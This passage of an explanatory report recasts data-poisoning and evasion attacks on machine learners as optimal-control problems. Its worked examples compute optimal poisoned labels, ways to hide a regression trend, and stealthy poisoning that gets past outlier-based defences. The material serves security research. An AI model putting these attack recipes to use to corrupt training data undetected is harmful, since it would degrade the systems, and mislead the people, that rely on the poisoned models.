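# Optimal-control models of poisoning and evasion attacks on machine learners

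## Background on learners, attacks and optimal control

Adversarial machine learning is the study of machine learning under attack. Some attackers doctor the data that a system learns from, others doctor the inputs it later judges, and defenders try to stop both. Such attacks can be described as problems in control engineering. The learning algorithm is the system being controlled, the doctored data are the means of controlling it, and a cost function adds up what the attacker cares about, chiefly the harm done and the amount of tampering. *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) gave this description its general form.

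### Learners

A supervised learner is an algorithm that takes labelled examples and produces a model for predicting the labels of new inputs. Each training item is a pair (x, y). The feature vector x is a list of numbers that describes the item, such as the word frequencies in an email, and the label y is the right answer, such as "spam" or a quantity to predict. A loss function ℓ(w, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters w predicts y from x, and training adjusts w to make the total loss small. Many learners also add a regularisation penalty λ‖w‖² to keep the parameters from growing large.

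Gradient descent is the usual way of lowering the loss. It computes the gradient ∇ℓ, the direction in which the loss rises fastest as w changes, and moves w a little the other way:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇ℓ(w(t), x(t), y(t))

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a model with a single parameter w predicts w·x, and the loss is half the squared error. If w = 1 and the next item is x = 2, y = 5, the model predicts 2, so the error is −3 and the gradient (error times x) is −6. With η = 0.1, the new parameter is 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, and the prediction for that item rises from 2 to 3.2.

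For this item, the update simplifies to w = 0.6 + 0.2y. An attacker who chooses the label y can therefore move the parameter to 2 with a label of 7, or lower it to 0.4 with a label of −1. The control view of poisoning is based on the fact that whoever chooses the data determines the learner's next parameter value.

This learner is sequential, meaning that it updates after each item, whereas a batch learner trains once on a whole dataset. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) points out that the order of the items makes no difference to a batch learner, but anyone who designs data for a sequential learner has to choose the order too. For example, suppose the data include a second item, x = 1 and y = 0. Starting from w = 1, the gradient learner ends at 1.44 if the new item comes second and at 1.54 if it comes first. A batch learner that minimises the total squared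 error ends at 2 in either order.

### Attacks

A poisoning attack manipulates training data so that the learner produces a model the attacker wants. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that keeps adjusting its threshold as legitimate email changes. An attacker who knows the algorithm can send emails designed to shift the threshold until certain spam gets through. An evasion attack, also called a test-time attack, manipulates the inputs to a trained model so that it errs, without changing the model. For example, a spammer could reword a message until the existing filter lets it through.

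NIST (2025), the American standards institute, makes the same distinction between training and deployment in its taxonomy of attacks. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, since the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and then has to show the same pattern at test time.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A whitebox attacker knows the victim fully, including its training data and settings such as η and λ. A graybox attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters. A blackbox attacker knows only what it can learn by observing or probing the victim. NIST regards blackbox attacks as the most practical and defends the study of whitebox attacks as a test against the worst case. Textbook optimal control assumes that the controller knows how the system responds, as a whitebox attacker does.

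### The control problem

Control theory deals with systems that change over time and that somebody can influence. Bertsekas (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, uses a homely example in which a material passes through a row of ovens and a controller decides how much heat each oven applies. It contains every element of the general problem. (In this example x is a temperature, following the custom of control theory, and has nothing to do with feature vectors.)

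- The state x(t) is what evolves: the temperature of the material after t ovens.
- The control input u(t) is what the controller chooses at step t, here the heat in the next oven.
- The dynamics f gives the next state from the current state and the control input, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). For the ovens this is x(t+1) = (1 − a)x(t) + a·u(t), where a lies between 0 and 1. The material keeps part of its old temperature and takes up part of the heat.
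- The constraint set U contains the control inputs that the controller may use. An oven cannot cool, so u(t) must not be negative.
- The running cost g(x(t), u(t)) is the price paid at each step. Bertsekas charges u(t)² for energy.
- The terminal cost G(x(T)) is the price attached to the final state, here r times the squared gap between the final temperature and a target. The number r sets how much a miss matters compared with energy.
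- The horizon T is the number of steps, which is the number of ovens.

The optimal control problem is to choose u(0), …, u(T−1) from U so as to minimise

g(x(0), u(0)) + … + g(x(T−1), u(T−1)) + G(x(T))

given the starting state x(0) and the dynamics f. Both the dynamics and the costs may change from step to step.

For example, with two ovens, a = ½, a starting temperature of 0, a target of 90 and r = 4, the best plan applies 40 in the first oven and 80 in the second. The temperature goes from 0 to 20 to 50, and the total cost is 1,600 + 6,400 + 6,400 = 14,400. The material stops well short of 90 because, at this value of r, the energy needed to get closer would add more to the total cost than the smaller error would remove. A controller that minimized only the first oven's energy cost when setting that oven would apply 0 there and 90 in the second, ending at 45 with a total cost of 16,200.

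The plan "40, then 80" is an open-loop sequence, a list of actions fixed in advance. A feedback policy is a rule that picks each action from the current state. For the second oven the best rule is u(1) = 90 − x(1)/2, which gives 80 when the material arrives at 20 degrees, as planned, so the list and the rule then have the same cost. If the material instead leaves the first oven at 60 degrees, the remaining cost is 8,000 under the list, which still sets the second oven to 80, and 7,200 under the rule, which sets it to 60. Bertsekas (2017), in *A Series of Lectures on Approximate Dynamic Programming*, treats this as a major distinction when outcomes are partly random, because the controller then optimises over functions of the state instead of lists of actions.

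Chance enters many attacks. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), for example, *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025)

 models an attacker who watches an online learner as it updates and whose corrupted item reaches it at each step only with probability ε; otherwise a clean item arrives. No list written beforehand can respond to which items got through.

### Two routes to a solution

In *Maximum Principle, Dynamic Programming, and Their Connection in Deterministic Control*, Zhou (1990) names Bellman's dynamic programming and Pontryagin's maximum principle as two major tools for optimal control problems.

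Dynamic programming starts from the end. It relies on the principle of optimality, which Bertsekas explains with a car journey: if the fastest route from Los Angeles to Boston passes through Chicago, then its second half is also the fastest route from Chicago to Boston. So the controller can solve the last step first, for every state in which it might begin, and work backwards. Write J(t, x) for the lowest cost still to pay when the system is in state x at time t. Then J(T, x) = G(x), and for earlier times

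J(t, x) = the minimum over u in U of g(x, u) + J(t+1, f(x, u))

For two ovens, the best heat in the second from any temperature x is 90 − x/2, and the remaining cost is 2(90 − x/2)². The best heat u in the first oven therefore minimises u² + 2(90 − u/4)², which gives u = 40.

The method produces a feedback policy directly because it computes a control for every state. Covering every state is also its weakness, since the computation must finish all states at one time step before it can move to the previous one. This is not a problem for the ovens, because linear dynamics and quadratic costs (the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR) give J a simple formula. Without a formula, J must be stored in a table, and a learner with only ten parameters, each divided into a hundred values, already needs 10²⁰ entries per time step.

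The Pontryagin principle follows a single trajectory instead. According to *Optimal Control* (2018), a textbook chapter, Pontryagin and his coworkers developed it in the late 1950s. It attaches to each state an auxiliary variable, the co-state p(t), which measures how much the remaining cost would change if the state shifted slightly. For smooth problems in discrete time with no active constraints, an optimal trajectory has to meet these conditions:

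- At the end, p(T) equals the slope of the terminal cost G at x(T).
- Going backwards, p(t) equals the slope, with respect to x, of g(x, u(t)) + p(t+1)·f(x, u(t)) at x(t).
- At every step, the slope of the same expression with respect to u is zero at u(t).

The oven plan satisfies the conditions. Its final temperature of 50 gives p(2) = 8 × (50 − 90) = −320, so one more degree at the exit would save roughly 320. The third condition becomes u(t) = −p(t+1)/4, which sets the second oven to 80. The co-state halves with each step back, so p(1) is −160 and the first oven is set to 40. The slope of J(1, x) at 20 degrees is also −160, which is a simple case of the connection Zhou studies between the two methods.

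This calculation does not use a table of states, which makes the approach attractive when the state has many dimensions. The difficulty is that a solver has to satisfy both a fixed state at the start and a condition on the co-state at the end. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so in a nonlinear problem a poor trajectory can also satisfy them. The result is an open-loop sequence for one starting point, so the problem has to be solved again after a disturbance.

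### From training-set attacks to control

The application to attacks grew out of work that had no time steps. In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) wrote poisoning as a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another. At the upper level, the attacker chooses a dataset to minimise the sum of risk (how far the learned model is from the attacker's goal) and effort (how far the data are from the original). At the lower level, the learner trains on that dataset. Mei and Zhu assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm completely, which they called a strong assumption and a starting point. In one experiment, they attacked a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible, trained on data about 1,600 wines. The fictitious attacker wanted alcohol to look like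 the only feature that correlates with quality. The optimised attack achieved this with an effort of 370, compared with 515 for a naive attack that moved each data point separately.

Their formulation borrowed from machine teaching, which Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines as finding an optimal training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. Knowing the target can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. It needs on the order of 1,000 random examples, or about 10 if it can choose its own queries. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just on either side of it. Poisoning is the same problem with a hostile teacher, and Zhu and colleagues list it as a special case.

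Teaching a sequential learner means choosing its training items over time, which makes it a control problem. *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (Lessard, Zhang and Zhu, 2018) treated teaching this way, and Zhu extended the approach to attacks in general in a paper the same year. Zhu argues that ordinary machine learning relies mathematically on concentration inequalities, which bound how far an average over random samples can be from the true value. These inequalities require items drawn independently from one distribution. An attacker's data are not drawn this way, so he proposes optimal control as the foundation for the adversarial case.

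The first half of that argument is hard to dispute, but the second half is a proposal, which the paper supports by translating known attacks into control problems, without new experiments or theorems. Zhu concedes that a unified view does not produce efficient solutions, that the dynamics of real learners are usually highly nonlinear, and that the framework mostly leaves out a defender who responds. He also describes the batch case as a degenerate, one-step control problem, equivalent to the bilevel problem researchers already had. The control view is therefore most useful for attacks that unfold over time.

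Later work fits that reading. The publication list of Zhu's group, *Adversarial Machine Learning, Security, and Trustworthy AI*, includes papers from 2019 and 2020 on poisoning online learners, poisoning reinforcement learners (which learn by acting and collecting rewards) and attacking forecasting models. Work on batch learners still uses the older form, as in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026), which models the attack as a bilevel problem.

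### Notation

Control theory uses x for the state, while machine learning uses it for the feature vector. Following Zhu, this report uses x only for the feature vector. The state in a poisoning attack is therefore w. In an evasion attack, the state is usually the input itself, so x is both the state and the feature vector. Any other state, such as the environment around a learner, is s, as in Zhu's lecture slides *Introduction to Adversarial ML*.

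| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, y | feature vector and label of an item |
| w(t), w* | the learner's parameters at step t, and the target model |
| s(t) | a state that is neither parameters nor an input |
| u(t), U | control input and constraint set |
| f | dynamics |
| g, G | running cost and terminal cost |
| T | horizon |
| J, p(t) | lowest remaining cost, and co-state |
| ℓ, η, λ | loss, learning rate and regularisation weight |

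## Poisoning as a control problem

Zhu translates poisoning into control terms twice, for a batch learner and for a sequential one.

### The batch learner

The batch example is a support vector machine that predicts +1 or −1 from the sign of w·x. Its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), is zero when an item is on the correct side of the boundary with y(w·x) at least 1, and grows linearly as y(w·x) falls below 1.

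- The state is the weight vector w. Training starts from scratch, so w(0) plays no part.
- The control input u(0) is the whole training set.
- The constraint set U contains every training set the attacker could produce. If the attacker can alter, add and delete items freely, that means all datasets of all sizes.
- The dynamics are the training algorithm: w(1) = f(u(0)), the w that minimises the summed hinge loss plus λ‖w‖².
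- The horizon is T = 1.
- The running cost g(u(0)) is the distance between the poisoned dataset and the clean one.
- The terminal cost G(w(1)) measures how badly the trained model serves the attacker's purpose.

The attacker minimises G(w(1)) + g(u(0)). Since f is itself a minimisation, this is the bilevel problem of Mei and Zhu, with G as the risk and g as the effort. It is also a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and knows how the follower will respond. The attacker leads by fixing the dataset, and the learner follows by choosing the w that minimises its training loss on that dataset. The learner minimises only this loss, so it does not play against the attacker.

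Zhu warns that control theory may have few algorithms for this one-step problem, and the two methods from the background section show why. With a single step, dynamic programming just restates the original minimisation. The Pontryagin principle sets p(1) to the slope of G at w(1) and then requires

(slope of g with respect to u) + p(1)·(∂f/∂u) = 0

This is the ordinary chain rule for a minimum. The derivative ∂f/∂u, which measures how the trained model changes with the data, is hard to compute because f has no explicit formula for most learners.

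### Replacing training by its optimality conditions

Mei and Zhu found a way to compute that derivative. If the training objective is smooth, convex and unconstrained, w minimises it exactly when the gradient at w is zero. That equation can therefore replace the inner minimisation. For learners with constraints, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions do the same job. The attacker is left with a single optimisation over the data and the weights together. Write the conditions as F(u, w) = 0. Then, where ∂F/∂w is invertible, the implicit function theorem gives

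∂w/∂u = −(∂F/∂w)⁻¹ (∂F/∂u)

For example, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty) with one parameter and one training item minimises (wx − y)² + λw². The gradient is zero when x(wx − y) + λw = 0, so raising y by one unit raises w by x/(x² + λ). If x = 1, λ = 1 and the clean label is 1, the learner ends at w = 0.5. Suppose an attacker wants w = 1 and minimises (w − 1)² + ¼(y − 1)², where the second term penalises changing the label. The best choice is y = 1.5, which gives w = 0.75 and an objective of 0.125. The objective is 0.25 if the attacker either leaves the label at 1 or raises it to 2, which hits the target exactly.

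When there are many items and features, Mei and Zhu move the data a small step down the attacker's gradient, retrain the learner, recompute the gradient and repeat. The method needs continuous changes, such as changes to feature values, so they left attacks that flip class labels for later work. It also needs a convex and well-behaved training objective, which support vector machines, logistic regression and linear regression all have. For the support vector machine, the derivative shows that changing an item affects the learned weights w only if the item incurs hinge loss.

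Their logistic regression experiment used Spambase, which describes 4,601 emails by word frequencies. The fictitious attacker wanted the spam filter to ignore the word "credit". The attack lowered the frequency of "credit" in spam and raised it in legitimate mail. Its effort was 232, compared with 390 for setting that feature to zero in every email.

Convexity matters because a zero gradient identifies the minimum only in convex problems. A neural network's gradient also vanishes at saddle points and poor local minima, so the zero-gradient equation would admit models that training would never produce. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* proves that regularised logistic regression has a unique trained model, which makes the replacement exact. But the attacker's unknown features multiply the unknown weights, so the combined problem is not convex and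 can be hard to solve. In tests on eight datasets, none of 128 one-hour runs of a global solver certified that it had found the best attack. A local solver, which offers no such guarantee, found damaging attacks on most of the datasets, usually in under a second.

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes back-gradient descent, which approximates the attack on a deep network without solving the inner problem. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González et al., 2026) uses a technique of this kind that stops training after a limited number of iterations and differentiates backwards through them. In control terms, each training iteration is a transition and the backward pass computes co-states. The multi-step view is therefore useful even for a batch learner, if it trains iteratively.

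### The sequential learner

With a sequential learner, Zhu's translation becomes an ordinary control problem. The initial model w(0) is the starting state, the control input u(t) is the training item (x(t), y(t)), and the dynamics are the learner's gradient update. The running cost now applies to each item, and the terminal cost is unchanged.

The timing of a change now matters. For example, the gradient learner from the background section, with η = 0.1 and w(0) = 1, might receive two items, both with x = 2 and a clean label of 2. Each update is w(t+1) = 0.6w(t) + 0.2y(t), so clean data leave the parameter at 1. An attacker who can change only the labels wants to reach w(2) = 2.36 with the smallest sum of squared changes. The first label loses 40% of its influence during the second update, so the attacker should change the second label more. The best labels are 5 and 7, which take w from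 1 to 1.6 to 2.36 with a sum of squared changes of 34. The sum would be 36.1 with two equal changes and 46.2 if only the last label changed. A batch least-squares learner would give the two labels equal weight, so the attacker would change them equally.

This calculation assumes that the attacker knows both clean items in advance. An attacker on a live data stream usually does not, and has to plan using a forecast of them.

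### What the attacker wants

The terminal cost expresses the attacker's aim. Zhu gives versions of the first four aims below, and the fifth is common in later work.

| Aim | Terminal cost G(w) |
|---|---|
| Exact target model | 0 if w = w*, otherwise infinite |
| Nearness to the target | ‖w − w*‖ |
| Any model in an acceptable set W* | 0 if w is in W*, otherwise infinite |
| A chosen item x* classified as positive | 0 if w·x* ≥ ε, otherwise infinite |
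| Distance from a good model | minus the loss on clean data, or minus the distance from the clean model |

An exact target is the strictest aim and may be impossible to reach. If no permitted dataset produces w*, every plan has infinite cost, so a near miss is scored the same as no attack. Penalizing distance from w* avoids this problem because plans that come closer have lower cost. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) studies whether a target can be reached, under the name "model poisoning reachability", and derives a threshold for the ratio of poisoned data that any attack needs to induce a given target.

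A set of acceptable models often describes the attacker's purpose better than a single target. It can also only reduce the effort required, since the attacker can choose whichever member takes the least. Mei and Zhu's spam attacker wanted zero weight on "credit", and many weight vectors have that property. Mei and Zhu picked one by training on a copy of the data with that feature set to zero, and rewarded nearness to it. The effort of 232 is therefore for approaching that particular vector, and another filter that ignores "credit" might have taken less.

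For a linear classifier, the condition w·x* ≥ ε restricts the weights to a half-space, and several such conditions together define a polytope. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) also treats misclassifying one item as a goal for the parameters, which the attacker must move from their clean values to values that give x* the wrong label. It proposes a "poisoning distance" to measure how far they must move, based on the gradient of the loss on that item with the attacker's label. This distance is only a guide to the attacker's effort, because data can move the parameters much more easily in some directions than in others.

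An attacker who only wants to do damage has no target. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025), on learning models for transport systems, includes an attack that moves the trained solution as far as possible from the original while keeping the change to the data below a fixed bound. Without a bound, an attacker on least squares could keep raising the labels and push the parameters towards infinity.

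Distance and loss are both imperfect measures of harm. Multiplying a linear classifier's weights and any offset by ten moves it a long way in parameter space but changes none of its decisions. Loss can also rise with little change in accuracy. In the logistic regression experiments on Spambase, raising the number of poisoned items from 5% to 20% of the clean training set increased the loss on clean data from about 908 to 998, but the drop in test accuracy stayed at about 26 to 27 percentage points.

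An attacker who wants to cause damage can also invent target parameters for the learner. The "KKT attack" in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) relies on the fact that poisoned data affect the test loss only through the learned parameters. It first uses a fast heuristic to find harmful "decoy" parameters, then looks for poisoned data that make those parameters satisfy the learner's optimality conditions. This is much quicker than solving the full bilevel problem, but the heuristic might choose a decoy that is hard to reach when an equally harmful model is close by.

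### What the attacker pays

Zhu mentions three measures of effort: the number of items changed, the total size of the changes, and, for a sequential learner, the length of the sequence. The last measure counts each step as 1, which suits an attacker who writes the whole sequence and wants to finish quickly.

The choice of how to measure effort can completely change the attack. Mei and Zhu showed this with yearly counts of the days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen between 1900 and 2000. A least-squares line through the 101 points slopes down by 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wanted to hide this warming trend by altering the records. When effort was the sum of squared changes, the best attack flattened the line by altering every point, because squaring makes one large change count more than many small ones. When effort was the sum of absolute changes, the best attack flattened the line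 by making a large change to the last point alone, because each day of change counted the same everywhere and the end of the record had the most leverage on the slope.

The problem can also set a hard limit on the attacker's effort. Zhu and colleagues describe one version that minimises the effort needed to reach an acceptable model and another that gets as close as possible to the target within a fixed limit. A limit on the number of items changed fits an attacker who controls a few accounts or sensors. It also makes the problem combinatorial, since the attacker must choose which items to change.

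However, the number of items changed can be a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that sensors in industrial networks often come from the same few suppliers and share vulnerabilities, so compromising another device takes almost no extra effort. An attacker in that position might well prefer many small changes to a few large ones.

### Teaching and adversarial training

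Machine teaching and poisoning have the same state, dynamics and terminal cost, and usually differ only in the running cost. A teacher builds a dataset from nothing, with a running cost that penalizes the dataset's size, while an attacker's running cost typically penalizes departures from a clean dataset.

A teacher and an attacker with the same target can even use the same data. To get w = 1 from the ridge learner above with a single item at x = 1, either one has to supply the label 2. The correct label would be 1, but the penalty shrinks the estimate, so the teacher has to exaggerate. Zhu and colleagues call a teacher who is allowed to do this "lying", while an honest teacher has to label each item as the target model would. Choosing the right exaggeration depends on knowing the learner. If λ is actually 2, the label 2 produces w = 2/3.

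Zhu also applies the framework to adversarial training, a defence in which the defender perturbs training inputs until the current model misclassifies them, then adds them to the training set with their correct labels. The state is again the model, each control input is an added training item, and each model update is a transition. The running cost is 1 per added item, and there is a terminal cost if the final decision boundary lies too close to the original data. In practice, adversarial training is a heuristic for this problem, since it picks items that fool the current model without optimising the whole sequence for the final margin.

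### Where the assumptions fail

The first assumption is that costs add up over the steps, which Zhu lists as a limitation. Suppose a defender raises an alarm when any label has changed by more than 5, or when the average label drifts too far. The risk of detection then depends on the largest change or the running average, which a sum of per-step costs can't capture. The attacker can fix this by adding the largest change so far, or the running average, to the state and including it in the terminal cost. But each such statistic enlarges the state, which quickly makes dynamic programming impractical. The batch formulation avoids this difficulty because g can be any function of the whole dataset.

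The second assumption, that a small distance from the clean data means a low risk of detection, is weaker. The attack on the Lake Mendota data that minimises the total absolute change leaves one extreme point, which is what Mei and Zhu advise analysts to look for. Many defences have no access to the clean data and instead check how well each item fits a model. Moving a point along a regression line preserves its fit, but moving it the same distance away from the line makes it an outlier.

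Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of detectability. Their attack uses a risk score based on where the injected points lie relative to the clean regression line. The score is lowest about one standard deviation from the line, where ordinary noise hides the points. They tested the attack against three defences on four real datasets with linear regression, assuming that the attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. At the stealthiest setting, most of the defences made the model's error worse than using no defence. These attacks did less damage to an undefended model than unconstrained ones did. The result applies to defences that discard or discount badly fitting points. Against a defender who keeps a trusted copy of the data, distance from that copy would be a sensible measure of detectability.

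The third assumption is that the defender does not respond to the attack. The learner retrains on whatever data arrives, but the attacker expects the training rule f to stay the same. Ordinary tuning can violate this assumption. In 2021 experiments by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, which *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* reviews, the learner chose its regularisation weight λ from data. As the number of poisoned points grew, λ rose, which partly compensated for the attack but also pulled the model's weights towards zero. An attacker who had planned for a fixed λ would have used the wrong model of the learner. If the tuning rule is known, an attacker can include it in f, but a defender who changes the rule in anticipation of the attack turns the control problem into a game between the two.

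## Linear learners and exact optimal attacks

The attacker who set two labels to 5 and 7 could compute the best pair exactly because the learner's next parameter was a linear function of its current parameter and the label, and the attacker's measure of effort was quadratic. This made the problem an instance of the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, regards as the simplest non-trivial class of optimal control problems. Recht points out that engineers choose their cost functions but usually can't choose the dynamics. The same is true of attackers, so whether they can compute the best attack exactly depends mostly on the learner.

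### The backward recursion

Take a learner with one parameter and dynamics w(t+1) = αw(t) + βu(t), where α and β are constants. Suppose first that the attacker wants to drive w to zero, with a running cost of qw² + ru² and a terminal cost of P(T)w², where r > 0, q ≥ 0 and P(T) ≥ 0.

Dynamic programming starts from J(T, w) = P(T)w². Assume that the lowest remaining cost at step t+1 is also a number times w², and write P for that number. One step earlier,

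J(t, w) = the minimum over u of qw² + ru² + P(αw + βu)²

As a function of u this is a parabola that opens upwards. Its slope is zero at

u = −Kw, where K = αβP / (r + β²P)

so the best input is a fixed multiple of the current state. Substituting it back leaves only terms in w²:

J(t, w) = P(t)w², where P(t) = q + α²rP / (r + β²P)

This is the Riccati recursion. J stays quadratic because the best u is linear in w, and substituting a linear function into a quadratic gives another quadratic. If the dynamics contained w², the last term would contain w⁴, and J would stop being quadratic at the first backward step.

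The same recursion applies to the ovens from the background section. With α = β = ½, r = 1, q = 0 and P(2) = 4, it gives P(1) = ½, which is the coefficient of x² in the remaining cost 2(90 − x/2)². For a learner with ten parameters, P becomes a symmetric 10 × 10 matrix with 55 distinct entries per time step, whereas a table of J needed 10²⁰ entries.

Few attackers want a parameter of zero. *Stochastic Optimal Control as Approximate Input Inference* (2019) shows that a nonzero target adds a linear term and a constant to J, and a constant to the rule for u. Zero-mean noise in the dynamics raises the expected cost by an amount that does not depend on u, so the best rule stays the same. If the features are known and the clean labels vary independently around a known average, an attacker on a live stream can therefore plan using that average and still attack optimally.

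The same mathematics gives exact attacks on linear forecasters, as Chen and Zhu (2019) showed in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, and on linear controllers, as in *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025). In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019), the victim, not the attacker, solves an LQR problem, using data that the attacker has poisoned.

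### Illustration: shifting a running mean

Suppose a learner tracks the average of a stream of numbers with the update

w(t+1) = w(t) + η(u(t) − w(t))

This is gradient descent on half the squared error, with a single feature that always equals 1. The learner starts at w = 0 with η = 0.5. The clean items are all 0, so each poisoned item u(t) is also the size of the attacker's change. The attacker wants w to equal 1 after three steps, with the smallest sum of squared changes.

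At the last step the new parameter is halfway between w and u. Only u = 2 − w hits the target, at a cost of (2 − w)². One step earlier, the attacker minimises u² + (2 − (w + u)/2)², and the best choice is u = (4 − w)/5. One more backward step completes the policy:

| Step | Best item from state w | Lowest remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| t = 2 | 2 − w | (2 − w)² |
| t = 1 | (4 − w)/5 | (4 − w)²/5 |
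| t = 0 | (8 − w)/21 | (8 − w)²/21 |

The learner starts at w = 0. The attacker sends items of about 0.38, 0.76 and 1.52, which move the learner to 0.19, 0.48 and 1. The cost is 64/21, or about 3.05, compared with 3.92 for three equal items of 1.14 and 4 for a single final item of 2. The best items double at each step because each later update halves the influence of an earlier item.

If a clean 0 replaces the second poisoned item, the policy in the table raises the last item to 1.90 and still brings the learner to 1, whereas the fixed list leaves the learner at 0.81.

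As with the Lake Mendota records, an attacker who minimised the sum of absolute changes would alter only the last item, for a total change of 2 instead of 2.67.

### Controllability as a number

For this learner, the final parameter is a weighted sum of the items:

w(T) = c(0)u(0) + … + c(T−1)u(T−1), where c(t) = η(1 − η)^(T−1−t)

The cheapest way to reach a given value is to make each item proportional to its weight c(t). Let W be the sum of the squared weights. Moving the parameter a distance D from 0 then costs at least D²/W. The squared weights form a geometric series, so

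W = (η/(2 − η)) × (1 − (1 − η)^(2T))

As T grows, the second factor approaches 1 (for η between 0 and 1), and the lowest cost of moving the parameter by 1 approaches (2 − η)/η, which is 3 at η = 0.5 and 19 at η = 0.1. At η = 0.5, the lowest cost is already close to its limit with three steps. At η = 0.1, it is 40.5 over three steps and 21.6 over ten, so the attacker gains much more from using extra steps when the learner is slow.

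Control theorists call W the controllability Gramian. With several parameters, W is a matrix, and the least control effort needed to move the state from zero to a vector v is vᵀW⁻¹v. Controllability originally meant only that the input can bring the state anywhere. *From Controllability to Information* (2025) notes that this yes-or-no property does not measure effort, whereas the Gramian does. *A Controllability Gramain Shaping with LMI Constraints under Bures--Wasserstein Distance* (2026) gives the corresponding long-horizon formula for stable systems in continuous time.

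Controllability in this sense can be measured before any attack, since W depends only on the update rule, the horizon and, in a regression, the features. W also determines the reachable set for a fixed budget. With a budget of 3 and a long horizon, an attacker can move the fast learner almost 1 in either direction, but the slow learner only about 0.4.

A learner that averages everything it has seen has a learning rate of 1/(t+1), which shrinks as data arrive, but its dynamics are still linear at every step. *Controllability scores of linear time-varying network systems* (2025) uses the same Gramian calculation for systems whose coefficients change over time. After T items every item has weight 1/T, so W = 1/T. The smallest sum of squared inputs that produces an average of 1 is therefore T, which the attacker achieves by setting every item to 1. For this learner, a longer horizon makes the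 attack harder. An attacker who arrives after n clean items needs a sum of at least 4n, achieved by setting the next n items to 2.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, found a similar contrast under a different constraint. Their detector keeps a running mean of normal data and flags any item more than a distance r from it. The attacker shifts the mean with items that lie just inside this limit, until the detector accepts a malicious item it would once have flagged. If the detector keeps all past items in the mean, the number of items the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the mean must move, a result that Nelson and Joseph had published in 2006. Kloft and Laskov showed that the growth is only linear if the detector computes the mean from a fixed number of items.

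For example, when the mean tracker fixes η at 1/n, each accepted item moves the mean by at most r/n, so a shift of k radii takes nk items. With a full memory, the steps shrink as the data accumulate, and the same shift takes about n(eᵏ − 1) items. For n = 100 and a shift of five radii, the attack needs 500 items with fixed η and roughly 14,700 with a full memory. But a long memory also slows the detector's response to legitimate changes in the data.

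### Labels and features in least squares

Online least squares has the update

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(w(t)·x(t) − y(t))x(t)

If the attacker can change only the labels, the features x(t) are fixed. The right-hand side is then linear in w(t) and y(t), and with quadratic costs the attack is an LQR problem whose coefficients change from item to item. If the attacker knows the upcoming features, it can compute the best labels exactly. Batch least squares is also linear in its labels, as the ridge example in the previous section showed.

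In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) describe learner dynamics as nonlinear "for all cases of practical interest", including gradient descent. This is too sweeping, because label-only poisoning of least squares is a narrow exception.

A changed label moves the parameters only in the direction of x(t). If a feature is zero in every item, no label can affect its weight, and if its values are small, a label change moves the weight only slightly. For the mean tracker with η = 0.5, moving the weight by 1 in three steps requires a sum of squared label changes of 3.05 when the constant feature is 1, and about 135 when it is 0.1, although the move then changes predictions by only a tenth as much. Over several hundred steps, the sum for the smaller feature falls to about 4, so its main effect is to slow the attack.

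The update is no longer linear when the attacker changes the features. With one feature, it is w(t+1) = w − ηx²w + ηxy, which multiplies the state w by x². The gradient learner from the background section had w = 1, η = 0.1 and an item with label 5, so a feature value x moves the parameter to 1 + 0.5x − 0.1x². The original x = 2 gives 1.6, and x = 5 leaves the parameter at 1. The highest value any feature can produce is 1.625, at x = 2.5, whereas an attacker who controls the label can reach any value.

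The recursion fails for the same reason. A quadratic terminal cost applied to this update contains x⁴, so the best x solves a cubic equation and the remaining cost is no longer quadratic in w. Some feature attacks on linear models still have exact solutions. For one batch problem, *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) proves conditions under which the best poison consists of copies of a single value.

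Restricting the attacker to labels isn't enough, because the loss matters too. In logistic regression, the gradient is linear in the label but not in the parameters. Labels that can only be +1 or −1 are a further problem, because the formulas for the optimal control input assume that it can take any value.

### Long-running attacks and the drop in accuracy

Many learners never stop training, so an attacker may want to hold one near a target indefinitely. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) analysed this problem for label attacks in *Attacks on Online Learners*. Their setup has three models of the same form: a teacher that supplies the clean labels, a student that learns from the data stream by gradient descent on squared error, and a target that the attacker wants the student to imitate. The student trains on clean data until it matches the teacher, and then the attack begins.

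For each batch, the attacker chooses a number a and replaces every label with

(1 − a) × teacher's label + a × target's label

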